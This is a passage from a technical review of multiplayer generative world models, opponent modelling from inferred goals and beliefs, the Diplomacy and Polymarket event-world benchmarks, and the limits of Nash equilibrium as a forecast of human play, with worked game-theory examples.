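3. It joins the four players' key presses in the same order as the views and passes the result to every part of the grid. Nothing specifies which keys move which car, so the network has to learn this from the recordings.
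4. Diffusion produces the next grid for all four players at once, and a decoder turns it into two video frames for each.

The largest version has 5 billion parameters and runs at 20 frames per second on one Nvidia B200 chip. Although it was trained on four-second clips, its picture quality stayed steady for five minutes, the longest period Hu and colleagues measured. Goals and collisions appear consistently in all four views.

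#### Four players or one

Hu and colleagues write that multiplayer models "substantially outperform" single-player ones because the extra views and actions reduce uncertainty. Their experiments support this only with enough training. A multiplayer step processes about four times as many views, so the same number of views allows fewer steps. With 1.6 million player-views, a multiplayer model trained from scratch collapsed. One that started from a single-player model recovered most of the loss, but a purely single-player model still produced slightly better images. With 3.2 million player-views, the order reversed, and the best result came from using a quarter of them for single-player training and the rest for multiplayer.

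These comparisons use an image score that measures how realistic the frames look, so a car that turns left when its driver would have turned right does not lower the score, provided that it looks like a car in *Rocket League*. The models' failures are more informative than the score. In the single-player model, a car that stayed out of view for longer than the model's memory lasts was often gone when the camera turned back, and sometimes a car merged into the ball. The multiplayer model largely avoided the first error, and Hu and colleagues never saw it make the second.

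#### Scale, physics and control

Hu and colleagues trained multiplayer versions with between 100 million and 5 billion parameters. Larger versions produced better video, although the two largest, with 2.5 and 5 billion, performed about equally well. To test whether the model represents the physics, they trained a simple readout to recover the ball's position from the network's internal activity. The error fell from 21.3 metres in the smallest version to 14.5 metres in the largest, on a pitch roughly 100 metres long. The network may encode the position more precisely in a form that a simple readout cannot extract, but this result alone is weak evidence that it represents the physics exactly.

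They also measured whether cars respond to their controls. A separate network tries to detect the pressed keys from the video, and they divided its accuracy on generated video by its accuracy on real video put through the same compression. A ratio of 1 means actions are as detectable in the generated game as in the real one. The standard single-player model reached 0.91. More data kept improving the ratio after picture quality had levelled off, and rarely pressed keys had the lowest ratios. The ratio closely matched human judgements of control.

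#### Actions that nobody took

Hu and colleagues list three errors that a multiplayer model could make: crediting a change to the wrong player, ignoring one player's controls, or mixing up the effects of several players. They do not report how often MIRA makes any of them, and they measured the control ratio only on single-player models. They did count how often cars acted without a command, and found roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps in about forty minutes of human play, or almost three a minute.

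The clearest example is at kick-off, where the model has learned one of Nexto's habits as if it were a rule. Nexto opens nearly every match by boosting towards the ball, and the model often boosts the car even when a human player holds back, although a car in *Rocket League* boosts only when someone presses the key. The model receives every player's actions, but the recordings contain almost no kick-offs without a boost, so they give it little basis for telling the habit from the rule. Similarly, a ball that nobody touches in the generated game tends to start rolling towards a goal, because balls in the recordings rarely lie still.

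The model does separate habits from rules in other situations. The training recordings contain no scene in which all four cars stand still, yet the generated cars stay still when nobody presses a key. The model also responds to people, who press keys more slowly and less regularly than Nexto. Hu and colleagues recorded about 2,500 further hours of matches in which some cars received random key presses, or none, for part of the time. They released these recordings but did not train on them. Training on them should help a model separate habits from rules, though perhaps not at kick-off, because Nexto controls the cars at the start of each round.

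### Where the players' choices come from

The table shows where each system gets its players' actions.

| System | Game | Source of the players' actions |
|---|---|---|
| WHAM | a four-against-four game | a user for one character, habits learned from recordings for the other seven |
| Multiverse | *Gran Turismo 4* | a user for each of two cars |
| Solaris | *Minecraft* | supplied for both players |
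| Agora-1 | *GoldenEye* | people or programs, for up to four players |
| γ-World | *Minecraft* | supplied for two to four players |
| Multics | *Counter-Strike 2* | supplied for four to ten players, along with their camera paths |
| MIRA | *Rocket League* | people or programs for any of four cars, an imitation of Nexto for the rest |

Most of these models can predict the results of players' actions but not which actions the players will choose. Multics, for example, receives the complete path of every player's camera as well as the button presses, so where each player goes and looks is fixed before the model generates the first new frame. *WorldCast* (2026), another model of *Counter-Strike 2*, generates the views of three teammates for whole rounds, but in those tests the states of all ten players come from a recording. If one teammate did something different, the recorded opponents could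 not respond.

WHAM does contain strategies, but they are stuck inside its picture of the world. A user who wants to know how the game would go against more cautious opponents has no input to change. (WHAM can also generate button presses for the character it follows, which is why "human action" is in its name.)

MIRA comes closest to containing both the rules and replaceable players. During training, Hu and colleagues randomly replaced some players' key presses with an "absent" marker, so the network had to predict those cars' movements from the scene alone. As a result, one person can play while the model drives the other three cars, and a developer can switch one of those cars to a different policy at any time.

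Hu and colleagues say that the model thereby "emulates a theory of mind", the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. Imitation is enough to explain the cars' behaviour, however. All the training matches come from copies of one fixed bot, Nexto, so a network that reproduces what Nexto usually does in a given scene will produce plausible driving without representing any driver's goals or beliefs. Hu and colleagues describe the driving as plausible but do not measure how often it matches what Nexto would have done.

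An imitation of Nexto also predicts a human opponent poorly, because a person who keeps losing the ball in the same way will eventually try something else. The live version of MIRA keeps only the last 20 compressed frames, or two seconds of play, so how the opponent took the previous kick-off cannot affect how it drives a car. This limit matters little when it imitates Nexto, which does not learn.

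MIRA's predictions for these cars can also depend on information that their own players have not observed, because it predicts all four cars in one computation that includes every view and every key pressed at that moment. This does little harm in *Rocket League*, since Nexto reads the whole state of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a model built this way could base the opponent's move on the user's. It would learn to avoid this only if the two moves were independent in the training data.

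### Generated worlds as training grounds

Several of the builders hope that programs will learn to compete and cooperate inside such worlds. Cameron argues that as players are added, the combinations of their possible actions multiply, and recordings cover a shrinking share of them. Programs that learn by playing against one another would encounter some of the missing situations, and their games would supply new data for the model. Cameron suggests that agents and world models could "co-evolve" in this way, each making the other's task harder. Policies trained entirely in generated worlds "may generalize" to new environments and new opponents without access to the original game.

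Guzel (2026), also for Odyssey, makes this case most fully in *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience*. Guzel proposes combining self-play with learning inside a world model. Self-play has produced very strong programs, including one that ranked above 99.8% of human players in *StarCraft II*, but they practised in the real game. Other programs, such as the fourth Dreamer, have learned inside a world model and then succeeded in the real game, but they learned alone. The hardest part of a team game is the behaviour of the other players. A world model that has learned how players behave could generate opponents aimed at a team's particular weaknesses, whereas a conventional level generator can only change the map.

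Self-play needs only a model of the rules that works for whatever the learning programs try. Generating opponents also requires a model of how players behave, which most of the multiplayer systems lack. MIRA has one, but it learned from a single bot, Nexto, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a style of play that Nexto never showed.

Agents competing inside a learned world would also have reason to exploit the model's errors, since some of the most effective tricks will depend on them. Guzel cites an experiment in which programs playing hide-and-seek exploited the simulator's physics in ways the researchers had not foreseen. A team training in MIRA might learn to leave the ball alone at moments when the model wrongly tends to show it rolling into the opponents' goal, which would be useless in *Rocket League*. Odyssey's PROWL system addresses this problem with an adversarial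 program that searches for the world model's failures and turns them into training data. Policies might then train without the original game, but correcting the model's errors would still require it, to establish what should have happened.

There are also practical obstacles to training a program inside these models. A learning program needs a reward, and MIRA outputs only video, so someone would have to read the goals off the screen, where the score is sometimes wrong just after a goal. Agora-1 makes this easier because its explicit state records each player's health. Speed is also a problem, since MIRA takes about 70 milliseconds to generate 100 milliseconds of play, which is only slightly faster than real time. Guzel notes that the programs that beat the world champions at *Dota 2* played the equivalent of many decades of games a day. At MIRA's speed, playing even one decade a day would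 take about 2,500 of its chips, unless running several matches at once on each chip took less computing time per match.

No published experiment appears to have trained competing policies inside a generated multiplayer video world and then tested them in the real game. The papers on Solaris, γ-World, MIRA and Multics evaluate picture quality, consistency between views and how well the video follows the controls. Cameron describes training inside Agora-1 as a future possibility and reports no results. Guzel's essay includes one demonstration of a learning team, in which five agents learn to concentrate their fire in *StarCraft II*, but it runs in the actual game. Guzel writes that no one has yet built a world-class team trained inside a world model, and lists stable training against changing opponents among the unsolved problems.

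The closest evidence for the builders' idea comes from models that do not generate video for people to watch. MAMBA and MATWM trained teams on predicted battles, and those teams won in the real *StarCraft II*, but against a built-in opponent that never learned. Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer trains opponents against each other in learned models of much smaller games. These results make the idea plausible, but they do not show whether a competitive strategy learned in generated video would work in the real game.

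MIRA is well suited to a direct test because both *Rocket League* and Nexto are available. Researchers could train two teams against each other in the generated game, then test them in real matches against Nexto and against new opponents trained specifically to beat them. If the teams won in the generated game but lost in the real one, they would have learned to exploit the model. If they beat Nexto but lost badly to the new opponents, the model's physics would be good enough to learn from, but self-play in the model would not have produced a strategy that is hard to exploit.

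## Predicting moves from inferred goals and beliefs

MIRA fills an empty seat with an imitation of Nexto, the bot that drove every car in its recordings. This imitation is a simple agent model, a model that predicts another agent's actions. Some agent models predict only the next action. Others reproduce the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not come up yet. The most ambitious estimate the agent's goal and beliefs and predict its actions from those.

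Models of habits, goals and beliefs can all give the same forecast in familiar situations. If a commuter crosses the same bridge every morning, a record of past mornings predicts the next one well. If the city then closes the bridge, a model of the commuter's habits still predicts the bridge, because the record contains no morning when it was closed. A model that includes the commuter's goal of reaching the office predicts a detour, and one that also tracks beliefs predicts that a commuter who has missed the news will first drive up to the barrier.

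A changed rule has the same effect in the variant of rock-paper-scissors with paper doubled, where an equilibrium player chooses scissors 40% of the time. If the organisers double the payoffs for scissors instead of paper, that share falls to 20%. A model fitted to the old moves still predicts 40%, while one that has identified the player's aim can compute the new share from the new payoffs, assuming that the player finds the new equilibrium.

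The last kind of model splits the forecast in two:

$$P(a \mid \tau) = \sum_{g,\,b} P(g, b \mid \tau)\; P(a \mid g, b)$$

Here $\tau$ is what the observer has seen so far, $g$ is the other agent's goal and $b$ its beliefs. The observer uses the first factor to infer the goal and beliefs from past behaviour, and the second to predict what an agent with that goal and those beliefs would do.

### Two scissors in a row

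Bayes' rule does the inference. Suppose an opponent belongs to one of two types, and the observer starts out thinking them equally likely.

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| scissors-lover | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| equilibrium player | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The opponent plays scissors twice. A scissors-lover does this with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and an equilibrium player with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so

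$$P(\text{scissors-lover}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.16} = 0.8$$

The forecast for the third round averages the two rows with weights 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 72% scissors, 16% rock and 12% paper. Rock is now the best reply and earns $0.72 - 2 \times 0.12 = 0.48$ points on average. If the opponent turns out to be the equilibrium player, rock is still no worse than any other move, because every move then earns 0 on average.

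A single rock from the opponent would return the probability to 0.5, since the equilibrium player is four times more likely to play it than the scissors-lover. If the opponent really is a scissors-lover, the odds in favour of that type double about every two rounds, so twenty rounds are usually enough to identify it. The method requires the opponent's true type to be on the list. Someone who plays scissors only until the observer switches to rock looks like a scissors-lover at first, and the calculation cannot identify this strategy because it includes only two types.

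### Goals that no record can separate

The calculation identified a habit, but the same habit can come from different motives. One player may want as many points as possible, while another cares only that the opponent gets as few as possible. In a zero-sum game, these aims rank every outcome in the same order, so two players with the same beliefs have the same best responses and can play identically forever. If they do, an observer who starts with equal probabilities for the two motives will still have equal probabilities after a million rounds, because each move is equally likely under either motive.

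If the organisers added a button that gives both players a point, the first player would press it and the second would not. An observer who had inferred the goal "wants points" could be right about every past move and wrong about the button. More rounds of the old game don't help, because an observer can tell the two goals apart only in a situation where they lead to different actions.

Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also explain the same moves. A player who always chooses scissors may like scissors, or may want points and expect opponents to choose at random, since scissors is a best reply to uniform play. More data could help distinguish these explanations, because a player who wants points should reconsider after losing to rock ten times in a row.

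### MetaMind

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model in which each agent infers the goals and beliefs of the others from their actions, without messages and without pooling the team's observations. It works in four stages:

1. Each agent learns a goal-conditioned world model from its own experience. The goal is a vector of numbers that every part of the model receives as input. An encoder turns the current observation into another vector, which Wang and colleagues call the belief, and further networks predict the next belief, the reward and the long-run value. The agent plans by trying out many action sequences in rollouts and taking the first action of the best one.
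2. The agent then trains two networks to run this process backwards. One estimates the goal from the actions so far, and the other estimates the belief from the current action and the estimated goal. Training needs no outside labels, because the agent practises on its own record, for which it has the true goal and beliefs.
3. A consistency check feeds the inferred goal and belief into the agent's own policy. If the policy does not return the recorded actions, training adjusts the backward networks.
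4. The agent applies the same backward networks to the actions of another agent, by analogy with itself. From the inferred goal and belief it runs its own model forwards to predict what the other will do next.

A final network merges the predictions about everyone else into a single summary that the agent uses for planning.

Wang and colleagues added the consistency check because several explanations can fit the same behaviour. The check removes explanations that would have led to different actions, but it cannot distinguish a player who wants points from one who wants the opponent to lose points, because both explanations fit the recorded actions perfectly.

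Their theorem on identifying goals has the same limit. For each goal on a list, the observer predicts every next action and measures the total error. Let $\delta$ bound the error that arises because the other agent's policy, dynamics and beliefs differ from the observer's own, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the errors under the true goal and those under any other goal on the list. If $\delta < \gamma/2$, the goal with the smallest total error is the true one. If another goal on the list produces the same behaviour as the true one, $\gamma = 0$ and the condition fails, however many actions the observer has recorded. It also fails if the other agent is too unlike the observer, because that makes $\delta$ large.

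#### Results in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on 13 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. It beat MARIE, which pools the team's information during training, by at most 8 percentage points on nine maps, and trailed it slightly on four of the easier ones. On a map where three soldiers face five, MetaMind won 80% of battles and MARIE won 72%, but individual runs varied by about that much. DCWMC, a decentralised model whose agents develop their own message code, won 46% there and came last of the three world models on every map. Inference from actions therefore did about as well as pooled training and much better than learned messages.

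In a second test, the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. MetaMind teams still won 63% of battles, while MARIE teams won 26% (both figures are averages of the medians on eight maps). Only the newcomer's habits were new, since the soldiers and rules stayed the same. MetaMind also uses a short record of the newcomer's actions to adapt its inference to that agent, which may explain part of the lead.

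#### Do others resemble oneself?

The fourth stage assumes that another agent who acts as I do has the goals and beliefs I would have. The StarCraft tests make this assumption easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues list the number of goals for twelve of the maps, and on nine of these every soldier has the same single goal, so there is no goal to infer. Even the replacement in the second test came from the same training method and had the same goal. There is no comparison with a version of MetaMind that lacks the backward networks, so we can't tell how much the inference contributes. A version trained on all the maps together, with 17 goals to distinguish, needed 12.3 steps on average to identify a goal, compared with 5.3 for versions each trained on a single map.

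The assumption is less reliable for opponents. An equilibrium player who sees an opponent choose scissors twice, and reasons by analogy with itself, would conclude that the opponent is also playing the equilibrium, because that is the only reason the player ever chooses scissors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial settings, especially those with many unknown goals, may violate the assumption. They also note that the inference fails when the observer cannot see the relevant partners.

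### Vectors, sentences and programs

MetaMind and some models of conversation represent a goal as a vector that people cannot read. MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models* describes one such system, Social-JEPA, which forecasts a text conversation between two people as a sequence of vectors, without writing out what either will say. A program on a crisis line could use it to compare how validating a caller's feelings or reframing the problem would affect the next three turns. On a test built with known hidden states, Social-JEPA's forecasts were about three to four times as accurate as those of text-generating models, and over a thousand times as fast. A real caller's level of trust is not known, so this result is only weak evidence of accuracy with people.

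*Social World Models* (2025) takes the opposite approach and writes down the surroundings, what each agent has observed and done, and what each is thinking. A language model predicts the next such description before choosing an action. This raised scores on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of difficult social scenarios, by up to 18%, but did not help every combination of models.

Language models can also state explicit hypotheses about an opponent. In the system that Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, describe, a model writes several guesses at another player's strategy in plain words, predicts the player's next choice from each, and keeps a score $V$ for every guess:

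$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

The reward $r$ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and a guess counts as validated when $V$ reaches 0.7. From a starting score of 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row. The program then passes its best guesses to the language model, which refines them. Across 30 test scenarios, including a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting the three items, the program beat other language-model agents in most cases. It also beat conventional reinforcement learning in three of four environments, even though those learners had trained for more than a billion steps.

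The scoring rule can penalise a correct hypothesis when the opponent randomises. If an opponent plays scissors in 80% of rounds, the hypothesis "this player prefers scissors" is true, but its prediction of scissors fails in the other 20%. Its average reward is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so its score tends to stay below the threshold. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because a hypothesis that assigns 20% probability to other moves loses little support when one of them occurs.

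Hypotheses about an agent are more precise when written as programs than as sentences. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short programs that might generate an agent's behaviour, and a statistical filter gives more weight to those that fit the observed actions. The method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods and was as accurate as humans at predicting what people would do in recorded games. *RevengeBench* (2026) also requires the inferred model of an opponent to be an executable program. Such a program is a policy, so it can supply moves throughout a rollout, and anyone can inspect it. But it may not include the agent's goal, and then its predictions can still fail when a rule changes.

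#### Good play without an accurate model

Success in a game is weak evidence that a language model has worked out what its opponent believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a repeated hide-and-seek game with two locations, played against programs whose beliefs and probabilities are known exactly. As the seeker, one small model trained by reinforcement learning won by about 38 points over 50 rounds against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, but by only 1 point against an opponent that models how the other player learns.

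Xie and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to report what the opponent expected it to do. Its answers were less accurate than always answering 50%. When they gave it the correct belief, the share of its choices that were best replies rose from 66.7% to 96.3%, over 54 decisions. GPT-5.4 was much better at using a belief than at inferring one. With only two actions, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same best reply, so a player can choose well even when its estimate is badly wrong.

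Predicting moves from inferred goals and beliefs requires memory. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models playing poker formed models of their opponents only when they could keep notes from earlier hands.

### Event worlds: Diplomacy and Polymarket

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two event worlds to measure how much worse a world model performs when it has to predict the other players as well as the rules. The paper defines an event world as one that several actors drive, that can change while the agent does nothing, and that is known only through a log of actions and observations.

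In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, the orders take effect together, and the rules determine the next board exactly. Ni and colleagues used records of human games played without negotiation. Polymarket is a betting market where a share's price, between 0 and 1, can be read as the probability of an event. Its logs contain the trades but not the offers waiting in the order book, so even someone who knows every incoming order can't be certain of the next price.

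In each world they set two tasks. Task J gives the model the log and everyone's next actions. Task S gives it the log and only one player's actions, so it also has to allow for what the others may do, the first factor of the earlier factorisation. They fine-tuned two open models from the Qwen3 family on 20,000 examples per world, half from each task. The results for the larger one, with 8 billion parameters, were:

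| | Task J: everyone's actions | Task S: own actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, whole next board correct | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| – movement phases | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| – retreat and adjustment phases | 100.0% | 40.0% |
| Diplomacy, units scored one by one | 97.7% | 84.3% |
| Polymarket, price falls, stays or rises within an hour | 65.5% | 60.2% |

Most of the interaction in Diplomacy takes place in movement phases, when units attack, block and support one another. In these phases, no model did better on Task S than a simple rule that carries out the player's own orders and leaves all the other units where they are. The unit-by-unit score of 84.3% is only slightly above the 81.5% that comes from predicting no change at all.

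The models did learn the rules. When given both players' orders, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted 69.6% of boards correctly in two-player games, which were not in its training data. Ni and colleagues also prompted OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol without fine-tuning it, and it scored 40.5% on Task J and 7.5% on Task S in the seven-player game.

The gap in Polymarket is smaller because a big order can move the price on its own. Knowing the other traders' orders improved the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by only about one point when the agent placed such an order, but by about 22 points when the agent did nothing.

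#### History, data and size

A longer record of the game helped little, although it should reveal the other players' plans. Adding one earlier phase raised a fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model's Task S score from 19.9% to 22.2%, but with ten phases the score was only 20.8%. On movement phases, the score stayed below 2% however much history the model had. In Polymarket, history added at most about 1.5 points.

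More data raised scores on Task J far more than on Task S. With 320,000 training examples, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 93.8% on Task J and 24.4% on Task S, and the gap grew from 44 points to 69. Model size had little effect on Task S. With 20,000 examples, models between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters all scored between 20% and 21%. On Polymarket, however, more data raised both scores.

Ni and colleagues also asked the models to write down the other players' orders before predicting the board. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20.8% to 22.9%. In a separate set of games with negotiation, giving a fine-tuned model the messages its player had sent and received made no difference to its predictions of the board.

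#### Rollouts and actions never taken

Errors about the other players compound in a rollout. Ni and colleagues fed the models their own predicted boards for five phases in a row. When given every player's orders at each step, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 94% on the unit-by-unit measure. When given only one player's orders, it scored 55%, and none of its final boards was entirely correct. On Polymarket, the fine-tuned models did better with a single forecast a day ahead than with 24 hourly steps, even though the step-by-step version received fresh trading data every hour.

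A planner also needs to predict the effects of actions that nobody took. The rules engine for Diplomacy can compute these effects by rerunning a phase with one player's orders changed and everyone else's held fixed. When the change made no difference to the next board, the 8-billion-parameter model still predicted a difference in 60% of cases on Task S and 29% on Task J. A model that has to guess the other players' orders may guess different ones for the original and the changed orders, even though the other players wrote theirs in secret and could not have reacted to the change. Its prediction then mixes the effect of the changed orders with the effect of the inconsistent guesses.

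Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, point out that negotiators may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model trained on recorded negotiations can therefore learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession would help when a negotiation is going badly. To test whether it has learned this, researchers can assign the concession, ideally at random, and compare the model's forecast with the other side's actual response. Of the 113 works that Jiang and Wang examined, only two used this kind of test in their main evaluation, one with students in a tutoring game and one with people judging how far to trust a robot.

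#### Plans that look too good

To test whether the models help a player win, Ni and colleagues had DipNet, a program trained to imitate human Diplomacy players, control the agent and all six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. It did so in 65.0% of games on the real engine.

The agent then played the same games inside the 8-billion-parameter model, which predicted the opponents' moves. It succeeded in 82.8% of these games, but in only 42.2% when the researchers replayed its orders on the real engine. Part of this drop occurred because a fixed list of orders cannot adapt when the board changes, not because the model mispredicted opponents. Plans made with everyone's orders available also did worse than live play, succeeding in 50.6% of games, but the model's estimate of 55.6% was only 5 points too high.

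The same pattern appeared in choosing between moves. When a model trained on 320,000 examples received the opponents' actual orders, it picked the best of ten candidate moves almost as well as the engine. When it received only the agent's orders, its choices were nearly useless. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain from its top choice also grew, but the real gain did not change. A larger set contains more moves that the model happens to overrate, and the planner picks those.

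#### What imagined games are good for

The same flawed predictions were still useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained new policies to copy the agent's orders from successful games, and tested each policy from 200 starting positions:

| Training games | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |
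| 1,000 real, starting from the world model trained on 320,000 examples | 59.5% |

With 200 games per policy, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Training on the mixture nevertheless worked about as well as training on twice as many real games, and the best policy started as a copy of the world model. Imagined games probably work here because DipNet chose the orders that the new policy copied. The world model only had to supply varied and plausible boards, and a sensible order for a board is worth learning even if that board would rarely arise against real opponents.

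### How much of the gap can close?

Some of the difference between the two tasks would remain for any model. Good players of a game with secret, simultaneous orders avoid being predictable, since an opponent who foresees an attack can block it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the stakes double whenever either player chooses paper, a forecaster who knows the exact equilibrium probabilities can predict the next move correctly only 40% of the time.

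This uncertainty compounds when a forecaster must predict all the other players' orders at once. If those players have 25 units between them, and the forecaster predicts each order correctly 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it gets all 25 right only 7% of the time. A model that scores 1.8% on movement phases may therefore still have learned something about the players.

Accuracy on single orders gives a better idea of how far the models fall short. The 8-billion-parameter model predicted 31% of the other players' orders, and a smaller one given three phases of history predicted 36%. DipNet, which was trained on far more human games, predicted 46%, so at least that much of people's behaviour is predictable and part of the shortfall is due to the models. Yet when Ni and colleagues passed DipNet's predicted orders to the engine, only 0.1% of the movement boards came out right. The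 whole-board score therefore barely rises when order prediction improves. Because of this, we cannot tell from its failure to rise with more data whether the models have reached a limit set by the players or have stopped learning for some other reason.

Randomness cannot explain the overrated plans. DipNet always played its most probable order in those games, so a perfect model of the opponents would have predicted every move. The task was harder because the world model had learned from people rather than from DipNet.

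The human share could be estimated from the opening. Every seven-player game starts from the same board with no history, so the spread of first orders across the nearly 20,000 training games limits how accurately any model could predict them. That spread would include both differences between players and deliberate randomising, which a model could not tell apart because the records do not identify the players.

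A planner can overestimate its plans when its model predicts a single move for an unpredictable opponent, but the unpredictability alone does not cause the error. Suppose a model must predict one move for the equilibrium player and predicts scissors. A planner that relies on it will choose rock and expect to win a point every round, although rock is worth 0. A model that gives the probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 is no more accurate at predicting the next move, but it gives the correct value for rock. The models in the Diplomacy tests each output a single board, and Ni and colleagues recommend that planners instead use a distribution over the other players' actions.

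## Nash equilibrium as a forecast of behaviour

A planner needs probabilities for the other players' actions. In a small game with known rules and payoffs, it can get them without any record of past play by computing the Nash equilibrium, which assigns a probability to every move. Programs built on equilibrium play have beaten the best humans at poker, but they rely on a guarantee about how well an equilibrium policy scores. Because that guarantee holds even if nobody else plays the equilibrium, it gives a planner no reason to expect the other players in a rollout to follow equilibrium policies.

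### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

Suppose that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ in which player 1 earns $v$ on average. Then

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge v \quad \text{for every policy } \pi_2$$

This is because $\pi_2^*$ is already player 2's best response to $\pi_1^*$. Any other policy earns player 2 the same or less, and player 1 gains whatever player 2 loses. In a game that favours neither player, $v = 0$, so the equilibrium player does not lose on average against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits this fact for the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker, even without human data.

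In the variant of rock-paper-scissors with paper doubled, the equilibrium forecast is badly wrong about an opponent who always plays rock, but the error does not lower the equilibrium player's expected payoff.

The guarantee covers only exact equilibria, and a program that is far from one can still beat top human players. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of *Diplomacy*, France against Austria, DORA scored 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. A second program, trained only to beat DORA, won about 86% of its games against DORA's most robust version.

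The guarantee also requires two players with opposed interests. Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, but two players can ally against a third who is playing an equilibrium strategy. In a cooperative game, two players can both end up with nothing if they follow different equilibria.

### Four premises behind the forecast

The claim that people will in fact play an equilibrium needs more support. It follows from four premises:

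- the modeller knows the payoffs that the players care about;
- each player maximises average payoff, given some beliefs about the others;
- those beliefs are correct;
- if the game has several equilibria, the players settle on the same one, and the modeller knows which.

If all players maximise their payoffs given correct beliefs about what the others will do, their strategies are best responses to one another, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The premise about payoffs then determines which game they are playing, and the premise about selection determines which of its equilibria they play.

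In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested such premises by having students play a series of games for cash, each only once. For every kind of game, they found one set of payoffs at which equilibrium predicts well, then changed the payoffs until it failed.

#### What the players care about

In one game, two people divide $5. The first proposes a split. If the second rejects it, the sum shrinks to 50 cents and the second proposes a split. If the first rejects that, both get nothing. A first player who cares only about money would accept a single cent in the second round, so the second player can get almost 50 cents by rejecting the opening offer. The equilibrium prediction is therefore that the first player demands $4.50. The average demand was $3.38, and 28 of 30 demands were below the prediction. When the sum shrank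 only to $2, the equilibrium demand was $3.00 and the average was $2.83.

Several theories explain such results by assuming that people also care how much the other person gets. If so, the players may be maximising something other than their own monetary payoff. An equilibrium computed from their actual preferences might fit the results, but the modeller would first have to infer those preferences from behaviour, and different preferences can produce the same behaviour.

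#### Maximising against correct beliefs

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one also pays a penalty $R$ to the other. If $R$ is more than 1 cent, each player earns the most by naming one cent less than the other, so neither should name 300. Once both see that, neither should name 299, and so on down to 180. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to name 180.

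With a penalty of 180 cents, close to 80% of the 50 students chose the equilibrium claim, and the average claim was 201 cents. With a penalty of 5 cents, a similar share of the same students claimed the maximum, and the average claim was 280 cents.

The size of the penalty affects the cost of a mistake but not the equilibrium. Against an opponent who claims 300, claiming 300 instead of 299 costs 179 cents under the large penalty and 4 cents under the small one. Under the small penalty, people who nearly maximise their earnings, and expect others to do the same, can therefore end up at the opposite end of the range from the equilibrium. The equilibrium claim would also have been poor advice under the small penalty, since against a claim of 280 it earns 185 cents, while a claim of 279 earns 284.

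Inexperience does not fully explain this. In an earlier experiment, where claims could range from 80 to 200 cents and the penalty was 5 cents, people played repeatedly against changing partners, and their average claim rose from about 180 to 196 cents within five rounds.

#### Which equilibrium

Suppose two players each choose L or H. They earn 90 cents each if both choose L, 180 cents each if both choose H, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing L and both choosing H are Nash equilibria, and there is a third in which each player chooses L with probability 2/3. Predicting which one the players will follow therefore requires information or assumptions beyond the definition of equilibrium.

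Which equilibrium people reach, and whether they reach one, can depend on a payoff from an outcome that should never occur. Goeree and Holt tested this in a game where coordinating on H pays both players more than coordinating on L, which makes H the natural prediction. They gave one player an extra option, S, that always pays that player 40 cents. Nobody who maximises should choose S, because tossing a coin between L and H earns more on average whatever the other player does. They then varied only the other player's payoff when that player chose L and the first chose S. When this payoff was 0, 80% of pairs coordinated on H. When it was 400 cents, only 32% did, another 16% coordinated on L, and more than half failed to coordinate, even though the equilibria were the same in both versions.

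How much players stood to lose by misjudging each other also mattered in another coordination game. Two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170, and each earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for each unit of their own. Any effort is an equilibrium if both choose it. Most people chose the highest effort when a unit cost 0.1 cents and the lowest when it cost 0.9 cents. A modeller could have guessed both results, but would have needed more than the list of equilibria to do so.

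### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

The clearest failure of Nash equilibrium as a forecast comes from a game with only one equilibrium. One player chooses Top or Bottom, and the other chooses Left or Right. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with the Top/Bottom player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, both players choose each option half the time. Among the students, 48% of those in one role chose Top and 48% of those in the other chose Left, which is as close to half as a group of 25 can get.

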